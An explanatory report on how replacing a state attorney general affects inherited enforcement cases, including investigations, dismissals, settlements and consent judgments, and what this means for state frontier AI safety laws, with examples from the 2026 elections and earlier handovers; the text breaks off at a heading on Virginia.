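# What happens to enforcement when a state attorney general is replaced, and what it means for frontier AI laws

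## What a state attorney general decides, and why the officeholder matters

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state. The attorney general advises state agencies, represents the state in court, and sues companies and people who break its consumer protection, antitrust, privacy and environmental laws. Most attorneys general are elected to four-year terms, and a large case against a company can easily last longer than that. A handover is the replacement of one attorney general by another, whether through election, appointment or resignation. It is a cross-party handover if the successor belongs to a different party. The successor takes over any investigations, lawsuits and court orders still open on that day, which are called inherited cases.

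A change of attorney general now matters for artificial intelligence because three states rely on the office to enforce new safety laws. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover developers of frontier models, which are the most capable AI systems. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage the dangers of their models, and must report serious safety incidents. If a developer doesn't comply, the states rely on the attorney general to sue. The laws' effect on a company therefore depends partly on whether the current attorney general wants to bring a case and whether the next one would continue it.

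### Who holds the office, and who works in it

Voters choose the attorney general in 43 states, according to NAAG, the National Association of Attorneys General. The governor appoints the attorney general in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming. Maine's legislature chooses one by secret ballot, and Tennessee's supreme court appoints one. MultiState, a government-relations firm, reports that elected attorneys general serve four-year terms, except in Vermont, where the term is two years. Popular election spread from the early 1800s, and no state has since gone back to appointment. Forty-five state constitutions establish the office, and the other five states created it by statute, according to Ballotpedia's *What are the responsibilities of state attorneys general?*

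A directly elected attorney general is independent of the governor, who ordinarily cannot dismiss the attorney general or order a lawsuit withdrawn. The two may even belong to opposing parties, as in Kansas, which has had a Democratic governor and a Republican attorney general since January 2019. Attorneys general also have no party leader to obey, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *State Attorneys General Post-Election Report 2022* (2022) points out, and each decides alone whether to work with the others. Appointment can tie the office much more closely to the governor. In Alaska, Hawaii and Wyoming, according to Stateside's *2026 Attorneys General* (2026), the attorney general serves at the governor's discretion, so a new governor may well appoint a new one.

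The law review article *Does Method Matter?* (2025) finds that elected attorneys general are also more likely than appointed ones to run for higher office afterwards. An attorney general can therefore leave behind a case they started for reasons unrelated to its merits.

Most of the career lawyers in an attorney general's office stay when the officeholder changes. Law firms that advise companies give different impressions of how much these lawyers, rather than the attorney general, determine what happens to a case. Morgan Lewis describes most offices as staffed by experienced prosecutors with "great leeway", and warns businesses that friendship with the attorney general is unlikely to help them. Foley & Lardner emphasizes the attorney general's influence. It says a new one may change the office's staffing, priorities and choice of allies, and that the appointment of deputies and bureau chiefs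 is an early sign of direction. The two accounts are compatible if the staff do most of the work and the attorney general picks their supervisors and makes the few most important decisions. But Foley & Lardner cites no case that a new attorney general stopped, and it has some reason to stress the effects of political change because it sells advice on the subject.

### From tip to court order

An enforcement suit is a state's suit against a company or person for breaking the law. Most begin with consumer complaints, a whistleblower's letter or a call from another state's office. Staff review these leads and drop most of them without consulting the attorney general, but someone in the office's leadership usually wants to approve a formal investigation of a large company.

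The office can then send a subpoena or a civil investigative demand, a written order to produce documents or answer questions, before filing any lawsuit. The company may comply, negotiate the scope or ask a judge to narrow the demand, and this can take years, mostly out of public view. The time limit for suing keeps running during this period, so the parties often sign a tolling agreement, a contract that pauses it while they talk. Staff do nearly all of this work, but the officeholder controls how many lawyers the investigation gets and can quietly stall it by assigning them elsewhere.

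Foley & Lardner warns companies that a demand from one attorney general's office can spread quickly to others. The result may be a multistate coalition, in which several attorneys general investigate, sue or settle together, usually with a few in the lead. In a separate survey, *State Attorneys General Elections in 2026*, the firm argues that replacing an attorney general can determine whether a state leads such a coalition, merely joins it or leaves.

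The attorney general then decides whether to file a complaint, the document that opens the lawsuit, and chooses which companies to name, which laws to invoke and how much to ask for. Cost limits these decisions less than one might expect. Morgan Lewis reported in 2022 that NAAG held a pool of about $250 million to support investigations and litigation, with repayment expected from any eventual judgment. Attorneys general of both parties also hire private lawyers for a share of the winnings. These arrangements also matter when a new attorney general takes over. The successor can less easily cite lack of money as a reason to drop a case, and a private firm that has worked for years without pay will press for the case to continue.

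Once the suit is in court, a judge sets the timetable, and the career lawyers exchange evidence with the defendant and argue the motions. The officeholder's main decision is now whether to settle and on what terms. Many settlements are consent judgments, which a judge enters as court orders, so the court can punish a company that violates one. If the parties do not settle, the case goes to trial, and the losing side must decide whether to appeal.

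After a court issues an order against a company, someone in the attorney general's office still has to read the company's compliance reports, follow up on complaints and go back to the judge if the company breaks the terms. If the attorney general assigns nobody to that work, the order remains in force but places little burden on the company.

The officeholder keeps all of these powers until the term ends. Attorneys general are never "lame ducks", in Morgan Lewis's phrase, because a suit or settlement on the last day in office has the same force as any earlier one. In the weeks after an election, an outgoing attorney general can file a case that the successor would not have brought, or settle one before the successor takes office.

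### Three kinds of litigation

State attorneys general sue companies, sue the federal government, and defend their own state's laws in court. Press accounts tend to mix these activities. NPR's *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* (2026), for example, treats price-gouging cases and challenges to the Trump administration as parts of a single shift. Successors have different reasons for continuing or abandoning each kind of case.

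In a suit against the federal government, the state typically asks a court to block a federal rule or order. Morgan Lewis wrote in 2022 that attorneys general tend to bring these suits when the other party holds the presidency. Republicans sued the Obama and Biden administrations, and Democrats sued the first Trump administration. A successor from the other party will often disagree with the purpose of such a suit, and withdrawing it may fulfil a campaign promise. In Kansas, Republican Kris Kobach sued the US Department of Education over a rule on sex discrimination in schools. Democrat Chris Mann, who beat Kobach in November 2026, had accused him of using the office for political theater and promised not to litigate on a political agenda. Partisanship does not settle every choice, however. Georgia's incoming Democratic attorney general, Tanya Miller, has said that joining her party's suits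 against the Trump administration would depend on whether they help Georgians.

When someone challenges a state law in court, usually as unconstitutional, the attorney general normally has to defend it, whatever the officeholder thinks of it. In December 2026 Ohio's legislature passed a bill that would require the attorney general to represent it in every case challenging the state's constitution or laws. *Ohio lawmakers pass bill limiting local judges' power* (2026, also carried by News From The States) reports that the House added the requirement after a Democrat, John Kulewicz, won the office. The House vote was 61 to 35, and the bill then went to Governor Mike DeWine. The timing suggests that the Republican majority expected Kulewicz to be reluctant to defend its statutes.

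Enforcement suits are less partisan than either. The defendant is a private company, the state may collect money, and attorneys general of both parties use much the same consumer protection and antitrust laws. NPR notes that they have acted together against tobacco companies, opioid distributors and social media platforms. Swain Wood, a former assistant attorney general of North Carolina who is now at the law firm WilmerHale, told NPR that the 2026 results would probably increase bipartisan coalitions on economic issues. His firm has clients in such cases, but the earlier coalitions give his forecast some support. A successor who abandons an enforcement suit has to explain why the company should no longer be sued, and possibly why the state should forgo a payment. So a new attorney general's withdrawal from a dispute with a federal agency is weak evidence that the same person would drop a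 suit against an AI developer.

### What can become of an inherited case

A successor can drop an inherited case, settle it for little or carry it on. Dropping a case means ending it without obtaining anything of value from the defendant. The state may do this through a dismissal without prejudice, which lets it file again if the time limit has not run out. A state that leaves a multistate coalition has also dropped the case for its own residents, even if the remaining members win.

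It is harder to judge whether a case has settled for little. The settlement can be compared with the sum the predecessor demanded and the terms other states won from the same company, and any limits it places on the company's future conduct also matter. A low figure alone does not prove that the change of attorney general lowered it, because complaints often demand more than the state expects to get, and a case can weaken as the evidence comes in.

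A successor carries on a case by litigating it to a judgment or settling it on terms close to those the predecessor sought. This can take very little deliberate choice, because the trial date is already set, the staff know the file, and the case continues unless the successor decides to stop it.

In a fourth outcome, the successor lets an investigation lapse before it becomes a lawsuit. Staff stop sending requests, the tolling agreement expires and the time limit passes. This leaves no public trace, because there is no court filing and the company has no reason to announce it. Filed suits are the easiest cases to trace and the most embarrassing to abandon, so a count based on court records will probably show more continuity than there was. Outsiders cannot correct for this by assuming that lapsed investigations were good cases, because some deserved to lapse.

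### The handovers of November 2026

Thirty states elected attorneys general on November 3, 2026. Stateside's *Attorneys General Races Overview and Results* (2026) lists the winners, 13 of whom are new to the office. WilmerHale's *2026 State Attorney General Elections* (2026) gives the number as 11, which may leave out the two who beat a sitting attorney general.

| State | Outgoing | Incoming | Why the office changed hands |
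|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Steve Marshall (R) | Katherine Robertson (R) | Term limit |
| Colorado | Phil Weiser (D) | Jena Griswold (D) | Term limit; ran for governor |
| Georgia | Chris Carr (R) | Tanya Miller (D) | Ran for governor |
| Iowa | Brenna Bird (R) | Nate Willems (D) | Lost to challenger |
| Kansas | Kris Kobach (R) | Chris Mann (D) | Lost to challenger |
| Michigan | Dana Nessel (D) | Eli Savit (D) | Term limit |
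| Nevada | Aaron Ford (D) | Nicole Cannizzaro (D) | Term limit; ran for governor |
| Ohio | Andy Wilson (R) | John Kulewicz (D) | Wilson was completing a predecessor's term |
| Oklahoma | Gentner Drummond (R) | Jon Echols (R) | Ran for governor |
| Rhode Island | Peter Neronha (D) | Kimberly Ahern (D) | Term limit |
| South Carolina | Alan Wilson (R) | David Stumbo (R) | Ran for governor |
| South Dakota | Marty Jackley (R) | Lance Russell (R) | Ran for Congress |
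| Texas | Ken Paxton (R) | Nathan Johnson (D) | Ran for US Senate |

Voters removed a sitting attorney general only in Iowa and Kansas. Most of the other handovers result from term limits or political ambition, so anyone, including companies under investigation, can foresee many of them years ahead. Eight of the 13 handovers keep the office in the same party. Foley & Lardner argues that even a same-party handover can change an office's internal hierarchy and its willingness to pursue large cases.

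All five cross-party handovers are from a Republican to a Democrat. Kansas was the last to be settled. The Associated Press called the race for Mann on November 6, after a close-race audit, and the margin was just over one percentage point, according to Johnson County Post's *Conservative crusader Kris Kobach loses Kansas attorney general seat* (2026). Mann will be the first Democrat in that office since 2011. Willems won Iowa by 51 to 49, and Miller won Georgia by roughly 11 points.

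These results give Democrats the office in 28 states and Republicans in 22. WilmerHale's total is 29 to 22 because it includes the District of Columbia. By that count, Republicans led 27 to 24 before the election. NPR estimates that about seven in ten Americans will live in a state with a Democratic attorney general.

Appointments add to the turnover. Alaska's Democratic governor-elect has chosen Jim Torgerson to replace a Republican's appointee (Smith, *Gov.-elect Kreiss-Tomkins announces attorney general pick*, 2026), and the legislature will vote on confirmation in the spring. The current deputy, Angie Kemp, will run the department until Torgerson starts in early 2027 (Alaska Beacon, *Alaska governor-elect names Angie Kemp as acting attorney general*, 2026). State AG Report's *2026 State Attorneys General Elections*, published before the vote, noted that Maine's attorney general has reached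 a term limit and Wyoming's may leave with the governor. That would give 15 or 16 states a new attorney general within a few months.

Ohio is due to have three attorneys general in less than a year. Dave Yost resigned in June 2026, and Andy Wilson took over for the rest of the year (Cummins, *Andy Wilson sworn in as Ohio's 52nd Attorney General*). Kulewicz is due to take office in January, and a company under investigation throughout will have faced all three. The three states with frontier AI laws are more stable for now, since Rob Bonta in California, Letitia James in New York and Kwame Raoul in Illinois all won re-election.

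## What the law lets a new attorney general undo

A handover does not end any lawsuits, because the plaintiff in an enforcement suit is the state. Justice Hagedorn explained for the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *Kaul v. Wisconsin State Legislature* (2025) that the attorney general's department obtains any penalty, refund or injunction on the state's behalf. If an officeholder's name appears on the court papers, the successor's name replaces it and the timetable stays the same.

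The successor can, however, decide that the case is not worth pursuing. How much a successor can undo depends on how far the case has gone. They can close an investigation without anyone's permission, but they need a judge's approval to change a court order.

### Investigations and the time limit for suing

Until the state files a complaint, a new attorney general can act alone. They can withdraw a subpoena, narrow it, or not reply when the company objects. A later attorney general could restart the investigation, but only while there is still time to sue.

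Suits under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), the state's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, must be filed within four years of the date the claim accrues. Justia's *Section 17208* (2023) and Counsel Stack's *California § 17208*, which reproduces the 2026 code, give the same wording. A claim usually accrues once all the facts needed to sue exist. New York's attorney general has six years to sue over persistent fraud or illegality. California generally allows only one year for suits to collect a statutory penalty for the state, and a court might apply that limit to penalties under SB 53.

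California's attorney general also serves a four-year term, so a UCL claim that accrues early in one term can expire before, or soon after, a successor takes office. This makes inaction harder to reverse than action, because a successor can drop a weak case but can't revive a strong claim that has expired.

Repeated misconduct is a partial exception to the filing deadline. In *Aryeh v. Canon*, a business owner sued a copier company in 2008 over violations that began in 2002. The lower courts ruled the suit too late because four years had passed since the earliest violation. According to Hinshaw's *California Supreme Court Continuous Accrual Principles Apply to 17200 Claims*, the California Supreme Court reversed them because a recurring wrong can create a new claim each time it happens. So if a company keeps making the same false statement to customers, a new attorney general can still sue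 over the recent instances, though a claim over a statement made only once eventually expires.

The state and the company can also pause the limitations period with a tolling agreement. The agreement survives a change of attorney general because the state is a party to it, but it usually runs for a fixed period, and both sides must agree to extend it. Companies sign these agreements mainly to avoid an immediate lawsuit. A company that expects a friendlier attorney general in January has much less reason to sign another extension in December. If it does sign, the successor decides whether to sue and can let the agreement run out. An outgoing attorney general who wants a case to survive is probably better off filing it, because the complaint preserves its claims while the suit is open and the successor would have to drop them publicly.

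### Dropping a suit already in court

The rules for ending a lawsuit vary from court to court. Under the federal rule, reproduced in Crushendo's *FRCP 41 Dismissal of actions*, a plaintiff may dismiss a suit just by filing a notice until the defendant serves an answer or a motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide the case without a trial. After that, the plaintiff needs either the signatures of all parties who have appeared or a judge's order. Some states use nearly the same wording, as in North Dakota Courts' *Rule 41. Dismissal of Actions*.

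California gives plaintiffs much longer. Under the California Court of Appeal's *Gogri v. Jack in the Box*, a plaintiff may generally dismiss a case, with or without prejudice, at any time before trial begins. Trial normally begins with the opening statements, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 581*. A plaintiff can also dismiss during the trial, but only with prejudice, so the state could never bring the same claim again. The law firm Severson describes a 2018 ruling in which a plaintiff did this as of right after both sides had finished presenting evidence. Under Tennessee Courts' *Rule 41.01*, a plaintiff can withdraw without prejudice even later, until the jury retires to deliberate, unless the defendant has a motion for summary judgment pending.

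In New York, a plaintiff can no longer drop a case on its own once the defendant has answered the complaint, according to the New York State Senate's *Voluntary discontinuance*. To drop the case after that, the attorney general needs the signatures of all parties or an order from the judge, who can attach conditions. Once the case has gone to the judge or jury for a decision on the facts, the judge can order this only if every party agrees.

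These rules do little to stop a successor who wants to drop an enforcement suit. They are meant to protect defendants, who may have spent heavily on a case and don't want to face it again, and a company will normally be glad to see the state drop the case. But the company may insist on a dismissal with prejudice, because under both the federal and the New York rule a dismissal is normally without prejudice unless the papers state otherwise. Both rules do treat a second dismissal by notice as a decision on the merits, so a state that files, drops, refiles and drops the same claim again can lose it for good.

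Even a dismissal without prejudice may be final in practice, because the time limit for suing may already have passed. New York gives some plaintiffs six extra months to refile after a court dismisses their case, but the New York Appellate Digest reports a ruling that denied this extension to a plaintiff who had asked for the dismissal himself. A successor who drops an old case can therefore say that the state may sue again when the deadline has already passed. The date the claim accrued is a better guide to whether the state can still sue than the words "without prejudice".

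Settling a case for a small sum can be more permanent than dropping it. If the state dismisses a case without prejudice, a later attorney general may still have time to file it again. A settlement normally includes a release, in which the state gives up the claims it sued over, so a later attorney general would first have to persuade a court to set the settlement aside. Believing that the state settled for too little is not sufficient grounds.

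### Consent judgments and out-of-court promises

A consent judgment is a court order, so it still binds the company after a new attorney general takes office. The new attorney general cannot cancel it alone. Its terms stay in force until the court changes them, unless the judgment itself provides for changes or sets an end date.

A party that wants a federal court to change a judgment usually relies on Rule 60(b)(5), which allows relief if "applying it prospectively is no longer equitable". Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), that party must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly, and must propose a modification suited to that change. California judges look for similar changes, but may also modify an injunction if doing so would serve the ends of justice. Electing a new attorney general changes neither the facts of the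 case nor the law.

In other cases, such as *Frew v. Hawkins* (2004), the Supreme Court has warned that consent judgments can deprive future officeholders of their legitimate powers. But in those cases the state was the defendant, and the order governed how its officials ran a public program. An order against a private company doesn't limit a new attorney general's powers in a comparable way, so a company would struggle to use this argument.

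A successor who agrees with the company will find it much easier to get the order loosened or ended, because if they ask the judge together, neither party argues against the change. The judge can still refuse, but would have to find the objections without their help.

A successor who dislikes a consent judgment could usually leave it unenforced, since a breach normally reaches the judge only if the attorney general's office reports it. Customers generally cannot bring a breach to the judge themselves, even if the order exists for their benefit, because they are not parties to the case. Some consent judgments appoint an independent monitor, which makes breaches harder to overlook, but the monitor usually reports to the attorney general, who may not act on the reports.

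Many investigations end in an out-of-court agreement, often called an assurance of voluntary compliance or, in New York, an assurance of discontinuance. The company agrees to stop a practice, and perhaps to pay, and the state agrees not to sue. Some states file these agreements with a court, but unless a judge has issued an order, a state cannot seek contempt penalties when a company breaks its promise and must file a new lawsuit instead. New York makes that suit easier to win by treating proof of the broken promise as initial proof that the company broke the underlying law. A successor can also undo these agreements more easily than a consent judgment, since the state and the company can usually rewrite an assurance between themselves.

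### Wisconsin's attempt to bind a successor

In most of these situations, the successor can act alone or needs only the company's cooperation. Wisconsin's legislature tried to change that in 2018. Democrats Josh Kaul and Tony Evers had just won the offices of attorney general and governor from Republicans, as WPR's *SCOWIS sides with Wisconsin AG in dispute over power* recounts. Republicans still controlled the legislature and passed laws limiting both offices before the winners took office.

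Before *2017 Wisconsin Act 369* became law on December 14, 2018, Wisconsin's attorney general needed the governor's approval to settle or drop a suit filed on the office's own initiative, and followed a state agency's instructions in a suit filed for that agency. The Act gave the decision to the legislature's Joint Committee on Finance, or to a legislative body that had joined the case. The limit on dropping cases was relevant to Josh Kaul, the incoming attorney general, who had campaigned on leaving a multistate suit against the Affordable Care Act, the federal health insurance law.

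According to Henning and Moore (2025), in *Legislative Oversight of DOJ Settlements*, settlements in suits the state had brought needed the committee's explicit approval. The committee could therefore block one by doing nothing. Kaul at first refused to discuss cases with the committee because settlement talks were confidential. The committee approved its first settlement only after the owners of a Milwaukee mini-mart, accused of selling synthetic cannabinoids, agreed to make their terms public, according to FOX6's *Panel OKs first settlement under lame-duck laws*. Hintz (2019), a Democratic legislator, writes in *Serious Flaws in Republican lame duck laws on display* that a few months later the committee met in private and declined to act on another settlement. The committee could keep a case open, but it couldn't make Kaul's staff litigate it vigorously. It could also delay settlements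 that would have brought the state money or changed a company's behavior.

Labor unions and taxpayers challenged the law as unconstitutional in every application. They lost in 2020, when the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in *SEIU v. Vos* that the legislature had a legitimate interest in at least some settlements. Kaul and Evers then brought a narrower challenge covering civil enforcement suits and suits the department files at an agency's request. They won in the trial court, lost in the court of appeals, and won unanimously in the Supreme Court on June 17, 2025.

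Hagedorn reasoned that the legislature makes laws and the executive branch enforces them. Enforcing a law includes suing someone for breaking it and deciding when to settle. The legislature may tell the attorney general which cases to bring and what to do with the proceeds, but only by passing a statute. It cannot give one of its committees a vote on how the attorney general uses the powers it has granted.

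The legislature gave two reasons for needing a vote on settlements. The first was that it sets taxes each year and has to know what income to expect. Hagedorn answered that it could require the department to report its settlements. The constitution gives the legislature control over money leaving the treasury, but not over every decision that brings money in. The second reason was that settlements can affect policy. One might, for instance, direct a landlord's payment to a housing charity that legislators would not have chosen. Hagedorn replied that nearly all enforcement affects policy, so this argument would let legislators take over any executive decision they disliked.

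For anyone who wants to bind future attorneys general, the most useful part of the opinion is its discussion of an 1849 law that ordered the attorney general to sue a man accused of embezzling from the state and to pursue the case to final judgment. The legislature cited the law as evidence that it had always shared control over settlements. Hagedorn saw nothing wrong with the law, because the legislature had set the limits of the case by statute and left the attorney general to carry it out. This suggests that a Wisconsin statute could require the attorney general to sue over certain violations, and perhaps forbid dropping the suits. Such a statute would still depend on the attorney general to prepare the cases properly.

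The ruling rests on Wisconsin's constitution and does not bind other states, although Hagedorn cited courts in Arizona, Louisiana and New Hampshire that also treat such litigation as an executive function. Henning and Moore note that committee approval may still apply when the department represents a legislator or a legislative body, and that a separate statute on opioid settlements remains in place. For ordinary enforcement suits, the decision may have left Kaul freer than attorneys general were before 2018, because Act 369 had also removed the governor's veto. Courthouse News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court settles political dispute over settlement funds* reports that the court later sided with Kaul on the proceeds, letting him choose which account within the state's general fund receives uncommitted settlement money.

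### North Carolina's narrower limits

North Carolina's legislature restricted the state's attorney general in 2024, also between an election and a handover. Krehely and Patterson (2025) report in *Senate Bill 382* that the governor vetoed the bill on November 26 and the legislature overrode the veto on December 11. Jeff Jackson, a Democrat, took office as attorney general a few weeks later. The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, describes this as part of a pattern of Republicans weakening a statewide office after losing it.

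The law bars the attorney general from making arguments in courts outside North Carolina that would invalidate a North Carolina statute. When legislative leaders take part in a case about a state law's validity, the attorney general may not contradict them, and the lead lawyer they choose makes the final decision on the state's position. The law also removes the attorney general's authority to intervene before the Utilities Commission. The practical effect of this change is unclear, because a year later the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Intervenes to Scrutinize Duke Energy Rate Increases* (2025) announced such an intervention.

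Another proposal, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Bill 58* (2025), would stop the attorney general from challenging presidential executive orders. Wake Forest Law Review's *North Carolina in Court* (2025) reports that the bill passed the Senate on party lines and then stalled in the House. When a colleague asked what would happen if Attorney General Jackson ignored the law, the bill's sponsor, Tim Moffitt, suggested repealing the statutes that give the office its powers.

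These measures mostly concern disputes over the validity of state laws and federal orders. Unlike Act 369, they place few limits on enforcement suits against companies. Jackson can still settle or drop an inherited consumer protection case without asking the legislature.

### The same case at four points

Suppose an AI developer advertises in California that its chatbot passed an outside safety test it never took. The developer withdraws the advertisement on June 30, 2027, so the attorney general's UCL claim expires around the end of June 2031. A new attorney general who dislikes the case takes office in January 2031, about six months before the claim expires. Local prosecutors can also sue under the UCL, but this example leaves them aside.

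If the predecessor has only sent a subpoena, the successor can end the matter by doing nothing for six months, until the deadline to sue passes. A tolling agreement that adds a year would move that deadline to mid-2032, still well within the successor's term. An attorney general elected in 2034 would take office too late to sue.

If the predecessor filed a complaint in 2030, the successor has to act openly to end the case. The successor can dismiss it without the company's consent until opening statements. A dismissal in March 2031 would leave the state about three months to refile, but after a dismissal in August it would be too late to refile, even if the dismissal was without prejudice. The successor could also settle for a token sum and release the claim.

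Now suppose the state has won an $80 million judgment at trial and the company has appealed. The successor can no longer erase the result by dismissing the suit, but the state could still agree to take less money if the company drops its appeal. If both sides asked the appeals court to wipe out the judgment, California law would require the court to consider the interests of the public and of people outside the case. The successor might instead defend the judgment half-heartedly, but the judges could still uphold it based on the trial record. If the state had lost at trial, the successor would have more power, because the loss becomes final if the state does not appeal in time or drops its appeal.

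Finally, suppose the case ended in 2030 with a consent judgment under which the company paid $50 million and agreed to outside audits until 2038. The company cannot demand its money back, and the successor needs the judge's approval to cancel the audits. The successor can still leave the audit reports unread, and the company may well notice that nobody is asking questions. But the judgment remains in force, so the attorney general who takes office in January 2035 can read the latest reports and take any continuing breach to the judge.

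## Inherited cases that successors dropped

The clearest examples of a new attorney general dropping action against companies are from handovers within one party. In Louisiana and Ohio a Democrat followed a Democrat, and in Florida a Republican followed a Republican. When the office changed parties, successors mostly reversed the state's position on federal rules and state laws. Events in Texas since the November 2026 election fit this pattern less clearly.

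### Louisiana's suit against Amgen

Charles Foti, Louisiana's Democratic attorney general, lost re-election in October 2007, finishing third in the primary. On January 14, 2008, his last day in office, he sued the drug maker Amgen. The suit accused Amgen of trying to monopolize sales of drugs to cancer clinics by penalizing clinics that did not buy enough Aranesp, its treatment for the anemia that chemotherapy causes. Buddy Caldwell took the oath as Foti's successor the same day. Caldwell was also a Democrat then, and became a Republican in 2011.

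Caldwell dismissed the suit without prejudice in April 2008, less than three months after Foti filed it. According to Claims Journal's *La. AG Drops Predecessor’s Case Against Biotech Company* (2008), the two sides were still arguing over whether the case belonged in state or federal court.

Allen Usry, a private lawyer representing Caldwell's office, said in Legal Newsline's *Louisiana AG drops Amgen anti-trust lawsuit* that the withdrawal was not a comment on the suit's merits. He said Caldwell was watching a similar case in New Jersey before deciding whether to refile. Amgen's lawyers had called Foti's suit a "mirror image" of federal cases there, so Louisiana could let other plaintiffs pay to test the theory. The theory had some value, since Amgen paid $200 million in July 2008 to settle one of the New Jersey suits, brought by Johnson & Johnson, which sold a competing anemia drug.

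The way Foti hired the state's lawyers probably also counted against the case. On January 11, three days before filing, Foti authorized James Dugan, a private lawyer, to represent the state. Dugan's firm had given $5,000 to Foti's re-election campaign, and a lawyer at the other firm on the case had given the same amount. In February, Caldwell told the Associated Press that Foti had left some "curious" cases at the end of his term, but didn't name them.

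Caldwell continued another case that Foti and these lawyers had started, a suit against some of the largest US insurers over their handling of claims after Hurricane Katrina. When he dropped the Amgen suit, Claims Journal reported that the office had not decided what to do about the insurers. The office later fought the transfer of that case to federal court and lost on appeal that summer. Caldwell seems to have judged the cases one by one.

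Foti filed the Amgen case on his last day, so Caldwell could drop it only in public. The filing otherwise did little to protect the case, because the court had set no trial date, the state had gathered no evidence through the suit, and the private lawyers had not yet put in years of unpaid work.

### Ohio's lead paint suit

Marc Dann, a Democrat, sued ten former makers of lead paint in April 2007. Dann resigned in May 2008 after a sexual harassment scandal in his office, and the governor's temporary appointee, Nancy Rogers, left the suit in place. Richard Cordray, another Democrat, won the election that November and voluntarily dismissed the suit in early 2009.

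The suit depended on the unusual legal theory that the companies had created a public nuisance, a continuing harm to the community that a court can order those responsible to clean up. An ordinary product-defect claim would have run into the time limit for suing, among other defenses, because the United States had banned lead paint for household use in 1978. The nuisance theory looked promising when Dann filed, because a Rhode Island jury had found three paint companies liable on it the year before.

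The Rhode Island Supreme Court unanimously threw out that verdict on July 1, 2008, reasoning that the companies no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children. Courts in Missouri, Wisconsin and New Jersey had reached similar results, according to Legal Newsline's *Cordray dismisses lead paint lawsuit*. Cordray agreed that lead paint was a real danger but said "not every problem can be solved by a lawsuit."

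The city of Columbus dropped its own lead paint suit in August 2008, a month after the Rhode Island ruling and months before Cordray took office. Its elected attorney had not changed, yet it made the same decision as Ohio on the same law, so the handover was probably not the main reason for Ohio's decision. Cordray was also generally willing to sue companies, and later became the first director of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

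Still, Cordray gave up a claim that had some chance of success. Rulings from other states did not bind Ohio's courts, and California cities and counties later won a nuisance suit against three paint companies, which settled for $305 million in 2019. A more determined attorney general might have continued the Ohio case to see whether the law would change.

### Florida's foreclosure inquiries

Florida's case never became a large lawsuit. In 2010, under Republican Bill McCollum, the attorney general's office began investigating law firms that handled foreclosures in bulk for banks. Homeowners and their lawyers had accused such firms of using false or carelessly signed documents to take people's houses. Pam Bondi, also a Republican, succeeded McCollum in January 2011. That May, her office told June Clarkson and Theresa Edwards, two of the lawyers leading the investigation, to resign or be fired.

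Clarkson and Edwards said they had received good reviews and suspected that their investigations had upset influential companies. Bondi's office cited poor performance. A state inspector general reviewed the episode and reported in January 2012 finding no wrongdoing by the office.

The inquiries also faced a legal obstacle unrelated to Bondi. A Florida appeals court ruled in 2011 that the attorney general could not use the state's consumer protection law to subpoena one of the firms, because its work on foreclosure suits was not "trade or commerce" under that law. The ruling undercut the inquiries into the other firms too. Bondi did not abandon the wider issue of foreclosures. One law firm paid $2 million to settle in March 2011, and Bondi helped negotiate the $25 billion settlement between five large mortgage companies and the state and federal governments in February 2012.

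It is therefore hard to say how much enforcement Florida lost through the handover. Removing two experienced investigators, for whatever reason, would slow almost any inquiry. But a court might have stopped much of their work on the law firms even if they had stayed.

### A wind farm contract in Rhode Island

A similar dismissal followed Rhode Island's change of attorney general in January 2011, though the dispute was of a different kind. The outgoing attorney general, Patrick Lynch, a Democrat, had asked the state's Supreme Court to throw out a contract under which the utility National Grid would buy power from Deepwater Wind's proposed eight-turbine wind farm off Block Island. Lynch's successor, Peter Kilmartin, also a Democrat, soon filed a motion to end the challenge, as promised during the campaign. According to Karmasek's *Kilmartin drops predecessor's lawsuit*, Kilmartin was reportedly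 the only one of five candidates who disagreed with the challenge.

Lynch was asking the court to overrule the state's Public Utilities Commission, which had already approved the contract. He had not accused Deepwater or National Grid of breaking a consumer law. By withdrawing, Kilmartin accepted the commission's decision and gave up no penalties or refunds. Voters had also heard the promise before electing him, which is rarely true when an attorney general drops a consumer case.

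The litigation continued after the withdrawal because an environmental group and two manufacturers that bought electricity from the utility had filed their own appeals. The court upheld the contract in July 2011, and a smaller wind farm of five turbines began operating in 2016. A company has more to gain from a change of attorney general when no one else can take it to court.

### Michigan after Schuette

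In Michigan, Democrat Dana Nessel succeeded Republican Bill Schuette in January 2019 and soon began withdrawing the state from lawsuits he had joined against the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Scott describes two of them in *Michigan withdraws from lawsuits over federal environmental rules*. One challenged the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's limits on carbon dioxide from existing power plants. The other, brought by the coal company Murray Energy, challenged the EPA's finding that it should regulate hazardous pollution from power plants that burn coal or oil.

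Nessel's office declined to explain the withdrawals. Michigan lost little by withdrawing, because it was not seeking money and other states and companies remained in both cases, so the courts could still hear the arguments. The Trump administration was already replacing the Clean Power Plan, and a federal appeals court dismissed the challenge to it later that year because the rule no longer existed.

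Nessel's office also dropped a group of criminal prosecutions, with much larger consequences. Schuette's special counsel had charged 15 current and former officials over the Flint water crisis, in which a 2014 change of water source exposed residents to lead and coincided with a deadly outbreak of Legionnaires' disease. Seven had made plea deals. In June 2019 Nessel's solicitor general, Fadwa Hammoud, dismissed the charges against the other eight without prejudice. Hammoud said the earlier team had failed to pursue all the available evidence and that the state would start again.

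The state did start again in January 2021, when prosecutors announced charges against nine people, including former governor Rick Snyder, a Republican. They had obtained the indictments from a single judge sitting as a "one-man grand jury", a rarely used Michigan procedure that replaced the usual public hearing on the evidence. In June 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court unanimously held that such a judge could investigate but could not issue indictments. Lower courts then dismissed the charges before any of the nine had gone to trial, and in October 2023 Nessel's office announced that the prosecutions were over.

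The Flint case was a criminal prosecution of public officials, so it is weak evidence of how often successors abandon suits against companies. It does show the risk of dropping a case to bring a better one. Nessel's office had the time, money and will to refile, which most offices lack after a dismissal without prejudice, and it still ended with less than Schuette's team had obtained. The original charges might have failed too, but lower-court judges had already ordered two of the eight defendants to stand trial, and the new team gave up that progress.

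### Virginia in 2026

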